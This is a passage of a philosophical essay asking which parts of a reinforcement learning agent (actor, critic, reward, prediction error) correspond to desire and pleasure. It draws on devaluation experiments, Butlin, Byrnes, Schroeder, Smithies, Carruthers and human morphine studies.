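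*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* offers good evidence that rats of this kind had learned to dislike the pellets. In a test without pellets, rats with an aversion pressed the lever as much as the controls but went to the food tray less often. When pressing produced pellets again, rats that had been given salt water instead of a drug pressed less, which the paper explains as direct punishment of the habit. Rats that had been given eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing at about the same rate as the controls.

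The amount of training also matters. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) devalued a flavoured drink by letting mice have their fill of it for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training then pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour. Adams found in 1982 that long training could make rats insensitive to devaluation, so an action that begins as goal-directed can apparently become a habit.

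### Applying the test to a policy

Suppose an actor-critic agent receives a reward of 1 for a pellet and 0 for doing nothing. After training, it presses the lever with probability 0.9, and V for the room with the lever is 0.9. An experimenter then takes the agent to another room and gives it pellets that now carry a reward of −1. The agent learns to avoid eating them there. This experience doesn't change its preferences in the first room, so when it returns, it still presses the lever with probability 0.9.

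If the lever delivers nothing, each agent's first press produces an error of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, whether or not its pellets have lost their worth, so the two agents' pressing declines in the same way. If the lever delivers pellets again, the error is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 for the agent with bad pellets and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the other, and their behaviour begins to differ. The rats with habits showed the same pattern.

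A Q-learning agent also fails the test, even though it acts on its value estimates. When it returns to the first room, its action value for pressing is still about 1, because it learned that value there and has not updated it since. Acting on stored values is therefore not enough for goal-directed behaviour. The agent must also represent which outcome the action leads to, so that it can use what it has learned elsewhere about that outcome.

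A defender of the policy could reply that it is a desire to press the lever, not a desire for pellets. That would explain why the pressing continues after the pellets lose their worth. But then every habit would be an intrinsic desire to do the habitual thing, and Nora would have intrinsically desired to walk down a street she had no interest in. We would naturally say that one rat stops because it no longer wants what the lever produces, while the other continues out of habit. If both rats act on desires, we lose that explanation and need a new word for the difference.

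The test classifies behaviour, however, so a sufficiently complex policy might pass it. If training included thousands of episodes in which some food became harmful, and the agent could remember what it had recently eaten, learning could produce a policy that stopped pressing as soon as the agent had been ill, with no separate planning component. Such a policy would have to contain a part that tracks outcomes and their current worth, and that part would be a better candidate for the desire than the policy as a whole.

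It is also unclear how much everyday action is habitual. In Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026), Shenhav objects that a brain controlled by a policy without values would need to have prepared in advance for every combination of environment and goal. That might work in an Atari game, but even brushing one's teeth involves several goals at once and occasional interruptions. If Shenhav is right, a simple policy is a poor model of most human action, and it would not be surprising if such a policy lacked our desires too.

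### Butlin's case that reinforcement learning produces goals

Butlin offers the most developed argument that a learned policy is more than a set of reflexes. Butlin holds that agents are exactly the systems that have goals. The argument starts from Dretske's view that an output is an action if learning connected it to an internal state partly because that state indicates something about the world. For example, a bird may learn to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system indicates red pellets.

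Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions count some systems as agents even though they don't seem to pursue anything. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its internal patterns for pandas came to produce the output "panda" because they indicated pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions. But AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback for each input specifies the correct output, and its outputs had no effect on which picture came next.

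In reinforcement learning, the feedback doesn't specify the right action, and each action affects the situations that follow. To do well, the system must learn to take actions that bring no immediate reward but make later reward available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. On this view, an agent is a system that produces outputs selectively as a result of a learning process with this sensitivity.

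The requirement also excludes some reinforcement learning. In the Left/Right example, a choice never affects a later situation, and Butlin says that systems for such problems are generally not agents. A system that learns which path at a fork leads to a room with a reward qualifies, even without a model of its surroundings. Butlin even accepts a method that records the total reward following each action and favours the actions with the highest averages.

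Butlin's view implies that an agent with a frozen policy is still an agent, because past learning still explains its outputs. On the reward theory, by contrast, an agent that can no longer learn has lost what made its states desires. The two views could therefore have conflicting implications for a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks and then released without its reward function. Butlin denies that a model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, because its outputs during that training never affect its later inputs.

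A harder case is a mimic, a second system trained by supervised learning to do what a reinforcement learning agent does in every state. Butlin holds that the mimic is not an agent, even though the two behave identically. Instrumental value explains the behavior in the training examples, but the mimic's learning process wasn't sensitive to it.

That is reasonable for functions, which depend on history, but less convincing for motivation. Whatever moves the original agent to turn left at the fork has an exact counterpart in the mimic, so on the simple action-based theory both have the same desires. Butlin's argument therefore supports counting the policy as a desire only if one already accepts something like Millikan and Papineau's version of the theory.

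Butlin also explicitly distinguishes having a goal in this sense from behaving in a goal-directed rather than habitual way. A rat that keeps pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat could still have a goal, since past learning favoured pressing because of what it led to. Butlin's argument shows that there can be a standard of success for what a policy does, but this is also true of a habit, so the argument doesn't answer the habit objection.

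*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), also by Butlin, draws a distinction closer to the psychologists' one. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward, using a model to predict the outcomes of their actions, are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency itself, identifying its essential property as the ability to model the outcomes of actions counterfactually. By that standard, a policy without such a model would not be an agent, though Butlin would count it as a minimal one.

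### How planning returns the motivating role to value

A planner passes the devaluation test. Its model predicts that pressing the lever will produce a pellet. After its experience in the other room, it estimates that a pellet is worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so it doesn't press, even the first time. But the search has to reach the pellet itself. If the planner looked only one step ahead, to a pellet lying in the tray, and used a value of 1 it had stored for that situation before the devaluation, it would still press.

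A planner of this kind uses estimates of reward and value to choose its actions, so the motivating role moves from the policy back to those estimates. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes such an agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. It has a value function, a learned model of the world, and a *reward model* that predicts the reward at each step. It can't query the true reward function about imaginary situations, so it uses these predictions to compare plans.

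Byrnes explains the design with a character called DEDRA, short for "desire-driven agent", who begins with no desires and acts on whatever desires she acquires. A "little demon" then adjusts them. If DEDRA gives a situation 10 points of desire and it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers her desire for it. The demon follows crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever she happens to be thinking about, without understanding the world or what her desires mean. In reinforcement learning terms, DEDRA's desires are the value function and the reward model, and the demon is the process that updates them.

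On this picture, the process that drives learning shapes desires but is not itself a desire. DEDRA also needn't want reward itself. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts certain reward signals, and discovers years later that certain events in her brain predict them too. By then, candy already predicts the reward, so little or no prediction error is left to make the brain events desirable, and she goes on wanting candy. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone has some desire for the reward signal, but that almost nobody cares only about that.

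Byrnes also suggests how an animal could respond to a change in its needs without relearning. Parts of the brain predict the consequences of a plan, such as eating a lot of food. The hypothalamus and brainstem then adjust the plan's desirability to the animal's current state, raising it when the animal is hungry and lowering it when the animal is too full. To explain the mice that had drunk their fill, these predictions would have to distinguish between flavours, since the mice kept working harder for the flavour they hadn't just had.

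The planner's value estimates match ordinary desire much better than a policy does. They persist, can concern particular outcomes, and combine with predictions to produce new actions, as Smith's version requires. But a standard critic could store the same numbers without affecting which action the agent chooses. If the motivating role is essential, then whether a value function is a desire depends on whether the agent uses it to act.

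Byrnes defines desire very broadly, as whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both options are available and under consideration. This includes an inability to resist another cigarette. If someone says that she didn't want to exercise but did it anyway, Byrnes would say that she must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. Byrnes regards this as almost a tautology, so it can't be used as evidence that value estimates control behaviour. Radioman would have a desire by this definition, but Nora would not, because she turned into the street without considering anything else.

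### The heroin objection

The LessWrong post that located human preferences in the critic relied on a similar account of planning. The commenter who raised heroin as a counterexample explained that the critic trains the actor on what has actually happened, so someone who has never taken heroin has not been trained to take it. Her policy may give taking it a probability close to zero, even though the first dose would produce an enormous learning signal.

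According to the commenter, information about a person's values is therefore partly in the actor. If a scientist could study a woman's reward circuits in isolation, heroin would appear to be among the best things in her life. She doesn't value it, but that results from everything she has learned, which the circuits alone don't contain.

The post's author answered that the critic has a large part in the decision to avoid heroin. People who consider taking it think of withdrawal, poverty and a ruined life, and the critic evaluates those outcomes as very bad, so it directly affects the choice when they plan. In habitual behaviour, the actor does what the critic has trained it to do, apart from errors in applying that training to new cases. The commenter thought this exception was the important part, since avoiding heroin comes from past training that conflicts with how the critic would respond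 to the drug itself.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "critic" for two things. The system that delivers reward would respond strongly to a first dose of heroin, but the critic in the strict sense holds learned predictions, and it may predict something terrible. The objection is therefore strongest against a theory that identifies desires with dispositions to receive reward. It resembles Pober's example of Marge, who would love frog legs but doesn't yet want them. Arpaly and Schroeder can also reply that, on their theory, a reward has to act through a representation, whereas heroin can affect the learning signal chemically.

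The objection succeeds against the critic in the strict sense only if people avoid heroin without evaluating it. A version of the devaluation test could help decide this. Suppose someone came to believe that a new form of heroin was safe, legal and not addictive. If only her predictions of withdrawal and ruin had kept her away, she should feel some temptation at once. If she avoided it from habit, the news would make no immediate difference. But a refusal wouldn't prove habit, because she might also dislike the idea of getting her happiness from a drug.

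## The hedonic role: which part, if any, corresponds to pleasure

Nora's pleasure in her tea is a feeling, but it also marks the tea as good, which leads her to finish the cup and go back to the shop. Examining an agent's parts can show whether one of them has a similar function, but not whether the agent feels anything, so any match with pleasure is only one of function.

Philosophers disagree about whether something that plays the role of pleasure without being felt would still be pleasure. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that pleasure can be unconscious, and gives the example of signals the gut sends to deep brain structures in response to sugar and fat. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder takes all pleasure to be conscious. On his view, a part of an agent that played this role without any feeling would be only a counterpart of pleasure.

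### Pleasure as a change for the better

Schroeder thinks of pleasure as a sense, like sight. According to his *Unexpected pleasure* (2008), we perceive through it the net change in the satisfaction of our intrinsic desires. If Nora's tea arrives just as she hears that a friend is ill, one desire is better satisfied and another worse, and how she feels depends on the net change.

A change has to be measured against a baseline. *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (Schroeder, 2001) suggests an average over a stretch of the past that is neither very recent nor very distant. In *Three Faces of Desire*, the baseline is what the person expected. This later version closely resembles the prediction error, which also compares an outcome with an expectation.

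Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness as the prediction error, leaving aside whether the agent experiences anything. Their formula, r + γV(h′) − V(h), is the usual one for prediction error, except that it uses the agent's whole history, h, instead of its present state.

One of their reasons for not equating happiness with reward is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best. If happiness were reward, an engineer could make an agent happier just by adding 5 to every reward.

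Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, without end, and γ is 0.9. Its discounted future reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Once the critic has learned this value, V, each reward produces a happiness of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Adding 5 to every reward eventually raises V to 60, but happiness is then still 6 + 0.9 × 60 − 60 = 0. The original agent is happy only while it is learning. If V starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the first reward gives a happiness of 1, the second gives 0.95, and the 46th gives less than 0.1.

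Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. Good and bad luck still affect the agent's happiness, but their effects cancel out on average. Daswani and Leike compare this to the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after a lottery win or a serious accident.

Another of their results has the stranger consequence that two agents can behave identically and receive the same rewards but differ in average happiness. Suppose two trained agents choose between Left, which gives 1, and Right, which gives 0, and both choose Right one time in ten. The actor-critic agent's V is 0.9, the average reward it gets, so its average happiness is 0. The Q-learning agent values the situation at 1, as if it always chose Left, so its average happiness is −0.1. It is hard to believe that the Q-learning agent is having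 a worse time.

Daswani and Leike also tested the definition on data from a smartphone experiment with 18,420 participants, who chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that used only the rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because expected rewards were close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

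#### How well the prediction error fits Schroeder's theory

The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder doesn't discuss fully expected pleasure or a pleasantly relaxed mood. For example, someone who knows that her tea is coming at eight can still enjoy it. Daswani and Leike avoid this objection because they equate pleasure with reward and use prediction error only to define happiness.

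Schroeder's 2001 baseline does somewhat better. If Nora has tea on alternate days and knows which days, each cup is better than her average and should please her, even though her prediction error is zero every day. But a daily cup would still give her no pleasure once her average had risen to match it. An agent built this way would also need a running average of its past rewards, which the standard design doesn't have.

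Another difficulty is that the prediction error responds to news as well as to satisfaction. Daswani and Leike divide happiness into "payout", the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and "good news", the change in what the agent expects later. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane, then hears over the intercom that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

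Only the payout fits Schroeder's definition well, because good news comes before any desire has been satisfied. He treats pleasure in imagining or remembering something as a misrepresentation of increased satisfaction, and he could say the same about good news. In the fork example, the error of 0.9 when the agent entered the room would then misrepresent a future reward as a present one.

In Schroeder's model of the brain, pleasure is a separate state that the dopamine signal normally causes, and he places it in part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The reviewer finds the evidence for this location weak, but the location matters less here than the claim that the signal causes pleasure. A standard actor-critic agent's δ carries roughly the information that pleasure carries on Schroeder's theory, but the agent has no further part that registers this information.

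### Pleasure in what one imagines

Schroeder explains pleasure in terms of desire. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, does the reverse. On this theory, to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in what you imagine when you imagine having it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. The more pleasure you are disposed to feel, the stronger the desire.

The usual pleasure-based theory ties desire to how a person feels when she believes that she has what she wants. Smithies rejects this because of cases like Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again, but would lose interest as soon as she learned that she would get the chance, or that she never would. She enjoys imagining the game, and she can find out what she wants by noticing how she feels when she imagines it. According to Smithies, this is why we can know our own desires in a way that we can't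 know other people's. One objection is that a depressed woman may want to keep watching a game that gives her no pleasure. Smithies replies that the depression masks her disposition to feel pleasure but doesn't remove it.

The closest match in a machine is an estimate of value for a situation the agent is only considering. Planners make many such estimates. They may assign a high value to a plan they reject for a better one, much as someone can enjoy imagining a life alone in the woods but prefer to stay with her family. Smithies accepts that such a person has some desire to live in the woods. The critic in a standard actor-critic agent could score an imagined state if another part supplied one, but no part does, so the agent only evaluates states it reaches.

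The sign of a value estimate is a problem for this match. Pleasure and displeasure are opposites, with indifference between them, but whether V is positive or negative can depend on an arbitrary choice by the designer. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every value. A situation worth −5 is then worth 5, although the agent has no reason to behave differently. The prediction error doesn't have this problem, because the added constant cancels out once the critic has adjusted. A planner could also avoid it by comparing each imagined outcome with the present situation and treating a positive difference as the counterpart of pleasure.

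Smithies would reject matching a part of an agent to pleasure by function alone. The Weather Watchers are imaginary creatures who care about the weather but cannot act. According to Smithies, their feelings would be enough for desire even if they had no effects. Smithies also considers David Lewis's madman, who feels ordinary pain when he holds his hand over a flame, but whose pain makes him keep it there. Smithies thinks the madman still wants the pain to stop. If the feeling alone makes a state a desire, we can't tell whether an agent has desires from what its parts do.

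### Pleasure as a signal of value

Carruthers holds that pleasure carries information about adaptive value, which the brain uses to make decisions and to learn how good things are. This specific role makes the theory easier to apply. When a person considers doing something, networks in her brain respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of her representation of the outcome, and together they make up her desire. Because the response can misrepresent the outcome's value, Carruthers agrees with Pober that desires can be correct or incorrect.

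Many philosophers hold instead that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or continue. Carruthers objects that people often enjoy completing an onerous task but rarely want it to go on. The theory therefore has to cover both enjoyment of what is happening now and anticipated pleasure.

In an actor-critic agent, the signals from the gut, which register food that the body has already received, are most like the reward, r. Pleasure in prospect is more like a value estimate, but it contributes to both learning and decisions, while the critic's estimate contributes only to learning. The action values of a Q-learning agent contribute to both, as do the value estimates of a planner that also learns from them, such as AlphaGo Zero.

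In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin responds to a possible objection to these comparisons, that nothing can be good or bad for a machine because it is not a living thing that has to maintain itself. Butlin argues that animals also have good and bad experiences connected with external events such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind them. If conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, a machine's lack of biological interests doesn't rule out such experiences.

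### Butlin's conditions and verdicts

A *valenced experience* is a conscious experience that feels good or bad. According to Butlin, besides being conscious, such an experience must pick out something, such as a current or imagined action, state or stimulus. It must also motivate a response that amounts to evaluating that thing, either immediately or through learning. For example, someone who dislikes the feeling of touching a bruise stops touching it, and someone who enjoys a beautiful view seeks it out again. But if past conditioning simply makes a person turn left at a junction, her turning doesn't evaluate the junction. Butlin tentatively adds that the experience must be an input to further cognition rather than a direct cause of action.

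These conditions count against the reward signal in a simple network that learns without a model. The reward changes the network's weights only after the network has processed an input and produced an action, so it cannot affect how the network processed that input. Butlin assumes that a valenced experience evaluating the input would have to arise during this processing, and concludes that the network has no such experience. But reward could still cause valenced experiences in other systems. For example, a network trained by algorithm distillation can connect rewards with the observations and actions that came before them, and this affects what it does next.

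AlphaGo's value network is a better candidate. It evaluates possible future positions, and its evaluations influence the program's moves through a search instead of determining them directly, so it meets all three conditions apart from consciousness. Butlin concludes that a candidate for valenced experience doesn't need ongoing reward or learning.

A deep Q-network is a Q-learning agent that computes its action values with a neural network. Butlin considers these values more like feelings of motivation than valenced experiences, because they are the output of the whole process of evaluating actions, not an input to further cognition. Carruthers also distinguishes pleasure from a motor urge, which leads to action unless the person inhibits it. An action value seems to combine the two, since it both estimates how good an action would be and makes the agent perform it.

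The critic in an actor-critic agent only partly meets the same conditions. When the agent at the fork enters the room, the critic's estimate of 0.9 evaluates the agent's current state. The estimate also produces a positive error, which makes the agent more likely to return. This is the right kind of response, but it happens only while the agent is learning. The prediction error evaluates what the agent has just done and makes the agent more or less likely to do it again. But its only effect is to change stored numbers, and it is doubtful that this counts as further cognition. If Butlin dropped the tentative condition about further cognition, the prediction error would be a much stronger candidate.

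States with this role may also arise without being designed. Butlin mentions evaluative representations in language models that affect which tasks a model chooses. These seem to come more from the model's imitation of a persona than from reinforcement learning.

### Desire without pleasure

One could reasonably conclude that no part of a standard actor-critic agent plays the full role of pleasure. The reward arrives after the agent has acted, the critic's estimate doesn't guide its choices, and no other part registers the prediction error. If so, and if a hedonic theory of desire is true, the agent has no desires. Schroeder would disagree, since he regards pleasure as a normal effect of desire, not part of it. Tan defends a similar claim about reward using an experiment in which people worked for a drug they didn't seem to enjoy.

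In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) studied five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. Every hundred presses turned on a light briefly. After the last hundred, the light stayed on for 15 minutes and the volunteer received the injection. According to Tan, volunteers had 45 minutes to finish, which requires more than one press per second. The injection contained either a placebo or one of four doses of morphine, and each dose was available for a week.

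| Injection | Who kept working for it | What the volunteers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The placebo did not sustain work | The standard of comparison |
| 3.75 mg | Four of the five | No difference from the placebo |
| 7.5 mg and 15 mg | All five | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | All five | They liked the drug and identified it as "dope" |

Tan writes that the volunteers rated the lowest dose as worthless in a separate study. Lamb and colleagues found something weaker, that the volunteers' reports on measures such as liking and detecting the drug were no different from their reports about the placebo.

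The volunteers were probably not pressing to relieve withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, point out that they showed no withdrawal symptoms when tested with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. Tan considers another explanation, that merely believing they were getting morphine pleased them, and replies that they would not work for doses below 3.75 mg. The only lower dose that Lamb and colleagues report is the placebo, but that is enough to support Tan's reply, because the same belief should have kept the volunteers working for the placebo too.

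A later experiment suggests that work for a low dose isn't just a habit. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000) let five men who used opioids work for either morphine or money. When the payment for each set of presses rose from $1 to $2, the men worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them working, but not for the highest, so they seem to have been weighing the drug against the money.

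Robinson and Berridge interpret the morphine result as a case of wanting a drug without liking it. They also describe cocaine users who reliably chose a 4 mg dose over a placebo, even though the users reported no effect from the dose and it had no measurable effect on their heart and circulation. The users often insisted that they had sampled both options equally.

This is good evidence that people will work for something without reporting pleasure from it, although the morphine study had only five volunteers and the result concerns a single dose. But people can report only the pleasure they feel, and Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness*, argue that liking can also be unconscious. In an experiment they describe, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The happy faces led people to pour and drink more of a sweet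 drink and the angry faces led them to drink less, but neither changed their reported feelings. The lowest dose of morphine may likewise have played the role of pleasure without the volunteers noticing, as Carruthers's theory allows.

Experiments on rats avoid the problem with reports by using facial reactions to measure liking. According to Anselme and Robinson, electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat more while their faces show more signs of disliking the taste. This is better evidence that motivation doesn't require even unconscious liking. But the current may have made the rats eat without making them desire the food.

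The volunteers worked for the low dose, and Tan infers that it was a reward for them. A hedonic theorist could say that they were motivated without desiring the dose, as Radioman is motivated to turn on radios. That is a strained description of someone who presses a lever 3,000 times for an injection, but the experiment can't refute it. Smithies has a better reply, because the theory requires pleasure in imagining the injection, not in receiving it. Lamb and colleagues measured the drug's effects, and a volunteer could have enjoyed the thought of an injection that then made no difference to how he felt.

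The volunteers could also feel pleasure, and they liked morphine when the dose was high enough. At most, the study shows that a creature capable of pleasure can have a desire whose satisfaction doesn't please it. This is useful evidence against the view that satisfying a desire always brings pleasure, but much weaker evidence that an agent with nothing like pleasure could have desires.

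## Which role is essential when the roles come apart

In people the three roles usually go together, so theories of desire seldom disagree about whether someone wants something. An engineer can separate the roles in a machine by removing parts, and two of the resulting agents are useful test cases.

In the *frozen agent*, an engineer has deleted the critic and the reward function and switched off learning, leaving only the actor's trained policy. The agent still balances the pole, or turns left at the fork, exactly as before.

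The *critic without an actor* has the parts the frozen agent lacks. It could be a system that rides through a building on a trolley that someone else drives. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it represents tea in the room, and it learns from its prediction errors which corridors tend to lead to tea. But it can't steer, and nothing it learns affects where the trolley goes.

### Learning as the essential role

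The common-cause argument relied on findings about the brain. A defender of the reward theory who wants to cover machines as well could argue more generally:

1. The essence of desire is whatever explains its familiar effects.
2. In a reinforcement learning agent, reward-driven learning explains what the agent is disposed to do.
3. What the agent is disposed to do doesn't explain why some outcomes are rewards for it and others aren't.
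4. So the learning role is the essential one.

The third premise is plausible. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls the reward function the agent's "North Star". A designer or biology fixes it in advance, and the agent can't revise it by learning, because learning needs the reward function as its standard of success. An agent rewarded only for cheese might go for grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no errors, it will choose the actions that lead to cheese.

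Differences in the strength of desires provide some further support for the reward theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants Cecilia, a child, to do well. This person may be more disposed to help her when wide awake than when sleepy, and more disposed to help now than in a month, without wanting her welfare any more. If a desire's strength were its influence on action, the desire would have to fluctuate too. A reward function can stay the same while its influence on action changes. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that will arrive in ten steps adds only about 0.35 to the present value estimate, but the reward is still 1. However, holistic theories can also treat the strength as constant, so the example counts against the action-based theory more than it supports the reward theory.

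The frozen agent is the best objection to the reward theory. It still corrects the pole whichever way it tips, but the theory implies that it now wants nothing, because no part of it produces a learning signal any longer. If it wanted the pole upright before the engineer deleted the other parts, this is an odd thing to say, since it would still do everything it would have done just before the deletion.

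A defender could reply that the desire is still there but blocked. This isn't plausible for an agent that has lost its reward function, but it is plausible for one frozen in a milder way. Suppose the engineer leaves every part in place and only sets the two step sizes, α and β, to zero. The agent still computes δ, but δ no longer changes anything. Nora keeps her desires under anaesthetic, so perhaps this agent keeps its desires too.

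But the reply leads to a worse problem. During the pause, the engineer installs a new reward function that gives 1 for Right and 0 for Left. According to the reply, the agent now desires Right. But it will keep choosing Left with probability 0.67 throughout the pause, and the reward for Right has not affected anything it has done, so it seems wrong to say that the agent wants Right.

The problem is in the second premise, where "explains" can refer to two different relations. The reward function caused the agent to acquire its disposition in the past, and that disposition causes its actions now. Similarly, a piano teacher may explain why a former pupil plays a passage as she does, even though the teacher isn't playing it. The composition of water, by contrast, explains why a glass of water is clear now. The reward function of a standard actor-critic agent never explains the agent's current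 actions in this second way.

The defender could instead make the theory historical, so that an agent desires P if P's acting as a reward shaped its present dispositions. Butlin takes a similar view of agency, holding that it depends on how a system learned. The frozen agent would then keep its desires. But Nora would also still desire tea after she has gone off it, when she turns into the street with the tea shop out of habit, because tea reinforced that turn.

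An agent that loses the ability to learn can keep some of what matters on a learning-based theory. AlphaGo's value network, for example, still guided its moves during matches, after learning had stopped. The frozen agent is a hard case because its designer built it to choose actions without using value.

### Motivation as the essential role

The case for treating motivation as essential is that we attribute desires to people chiefly to explain what they do or would do. A state that could never affect someone's actions would explain none of them. If the purpose of the concept is to explain action, then the ability to motivate action is part of what a desire is. On this view, the frozen agent has desires but the passenger on the trolley has none.

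The mathematics of the critic makes it hard to believe that the passenger wants tea, although anyone persuaded by the Weather Watchers will object that it could want tea without being able to do anything about it. Suppose the designer changes the sign of every reward, so that tea counts as −1. If V starts at 0, every value estimate and prediction error changes sign too, and the critic learns just as fast. Nothing inside the critic makes one version like tea and the other dislike it. An actor would break this symmetry, because a positive error makes it more likely to repeat an action and a negative error makes it less likely.

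The same learning rule can predict quantities that nobody would call rewards. If r is the last hour's rainfall in millimetres, V becomes a forecast of rainfall in which rain that comes sooner counts for more. The program surely doesn't want rain, but it differs from the passenger only in what r measures.

The Weather Watchers avoid this objection because they feel hope and despair, and swapping those feelings would make a difference. A defender of the reward theory can also avoid it by insisting that a learning signal must reinforce something. The passenger's errors reinforce nothing, since they only correct its forecasts. The sign of the error would matter in a motionless creature whose patterns of thought became more frequent after sunshine. That creature would in effect have an actor that produces thoughts, and Barto allowed for actors that don't control overt movement. This is a good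 reply, but it weakens the contrast between the two roles, because learning would count towards desire only where it changed what the creature is disposed to do or think.

The other objection concerns agents that act from a bare disposition, as Radioman does. According to Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, the philosopher Zina Ward argues that a state that directs behaviour is more than a trigger because it brings about its outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any one specific behaviour. Ward is writing about representation, but a motivation theorist could apply the same condition to desire.

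Each preference stored in the frozen agent fails the condition, because the preference for Left can only make Left more likely. The action values of a Q-learning agent fail it for the same reason. The policy as a whole comes closer to meeting it, because it keeps the pole up by moving the cart forwards in some states and backwards in others, so the outcome doesn't depend on either movement alone. Whether the policy is a bare trigger therefore depends on whether one looks at its parts separately or at the whole.

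### No essential role

Holists argue from counterexamples to the other theories. The Weather Watchers seem to want sunshine without any disposition to act, so motivation isn't necessary for desire. Radioman seems to have the motivation without the desire, so it isn't sufficient either. A depressed woman may still want to watch a game that gives her no pleasure. If a drug stopped Nora from learning anything for an afternoon, she could surely still want tea. Since each feature can be missing, holists conclude that a desire must only have enough of them.

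Some of these examples are stronger than others. Smithies would say that depression only masks the woman's disposition to feel pleasure, and a reward theorist could say that the drug only blocks Nora's learning. To show that a feature is unnecessary, the holist needs a creature that lacks even the disposition for it, and the Weather Watchers are the only clear case here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists features that a holist might count toward desire, including dispositions to act and to feel pleasure, believing that the desired thing is good, and attending to reasons to have it. It also lists platitudes, such as that creatures tend to desire what they need to survive and that relevant news catches their attention. Learning from reward isn't on the list, though a holist could add it. A standard actor-critic agent would then have two of the main features, acting and learning,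 and nothing much like the others. Holists require only that an agent have enough of the features, which is too vague a condition to settle whether two are sufficient.

David Lewis thought that the features of desire must all belong to one internal state. He defined mental states as the typical causes of their familiar effects, so an injured person can still have a desire that no longer moves her. But this definition doesn't help with the frozen agent, because even in an ordinary actor-critic agent no single part both chooses actions and drives learning.

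A functionalist could treat the reward function, the critic and the actor together as one complex state, but would then have to explain what unites these parts. The policy of a machine in Lisbon chooses actions and the critic of an unrelated machine in Toronto drives learning, but nobody would say that together they make up a desire.

Donald Davidson's interpretationism avoids this problem, because it looks at the behaviour of the whole organism. An interpreter follows general principles, such as treating the creature as consistent in its choice of means to ends. How the insides divide the work doesn't matter. While a frozen agent and a learning agent behave alike, they have the same desires, and the passenger on the trolley, which does nothing, has none. (Davidson himself set a much higher standard, since he denied that creatures without language have beliefs at all.)

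Interpretationism has trouble with the agent in the devaluation test, which refuses pellets in one room, then goes next door and presses a lever that produces them. Based on this behaviour alone, an interpreter could say either that the agent wants to press the lever for its own sake, or that it dislikes pellets and has forgotten what the lever does. An engineer can inspect the agent and find that neither is right, because it never had any information about what the lever produces. Interpretationism makes no use of the agent's mechanism, which is a real drawback when that mechanism is open to inspection.

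### No single thing to find

The fourth answer is that "desire" doesn't name one thing. This answer rests on the rule that a term no longer belongs in scientific explanations if it turns out to name more than one kind, as "jade" did.

Griffiths could still talk about anger after applying the rule to emotion. According to Pober, he identified basic emotions such as anger with states of a mechanism called an affect program, which causes the faster heartbeat, adrenaline and facial expression typical of anger.

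The parallel argument about desire has three premises. "Desire" is supposed to name the common cause of certain effects, including action and learning. In an actor-critic agent, action and learning have different causes. A term for a common cause has no place in explanation when no such cause exists. It follows that the agent has no desires, or that we should replace the word with several narrower notions.

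Haas has suggested reward and expected value as candidates for these notions. Carruthers distinguishes desires that involve pleasure or displeasure from goal states, and thinks many philosophers confuse the two. De Font-Reaulx separates the signal that teaches an animal from the quantity it pursues. "A Conflation of Valences", a dissertation chapter as described by the University of Michigan, also separates pleasure from learning, arguing that identifying hedonic experience with reward signals is empirically implausible.

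#### Prediction error as the common cause

The second premise may seem hasty. Sripada (2026) notes in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that an actor-critic agent updates its policy and value function with the same prediction error. The prediction error may therefore be the missing common cause.

The agent computes a prediction error only after it has acted, so the error changes its disposition to act later but doesn't directly produce any action. Dopamine seems to do more than this in the brain. People with the most severe Parkinson's disease can't move voluntarily, although they learned how to move long ago. A trained actor-critic agent, however, can act just as well without computing prediction errors. So even if dopamine is the common cause of action and learning in people, the prediction error isn't their common cause in the agent.

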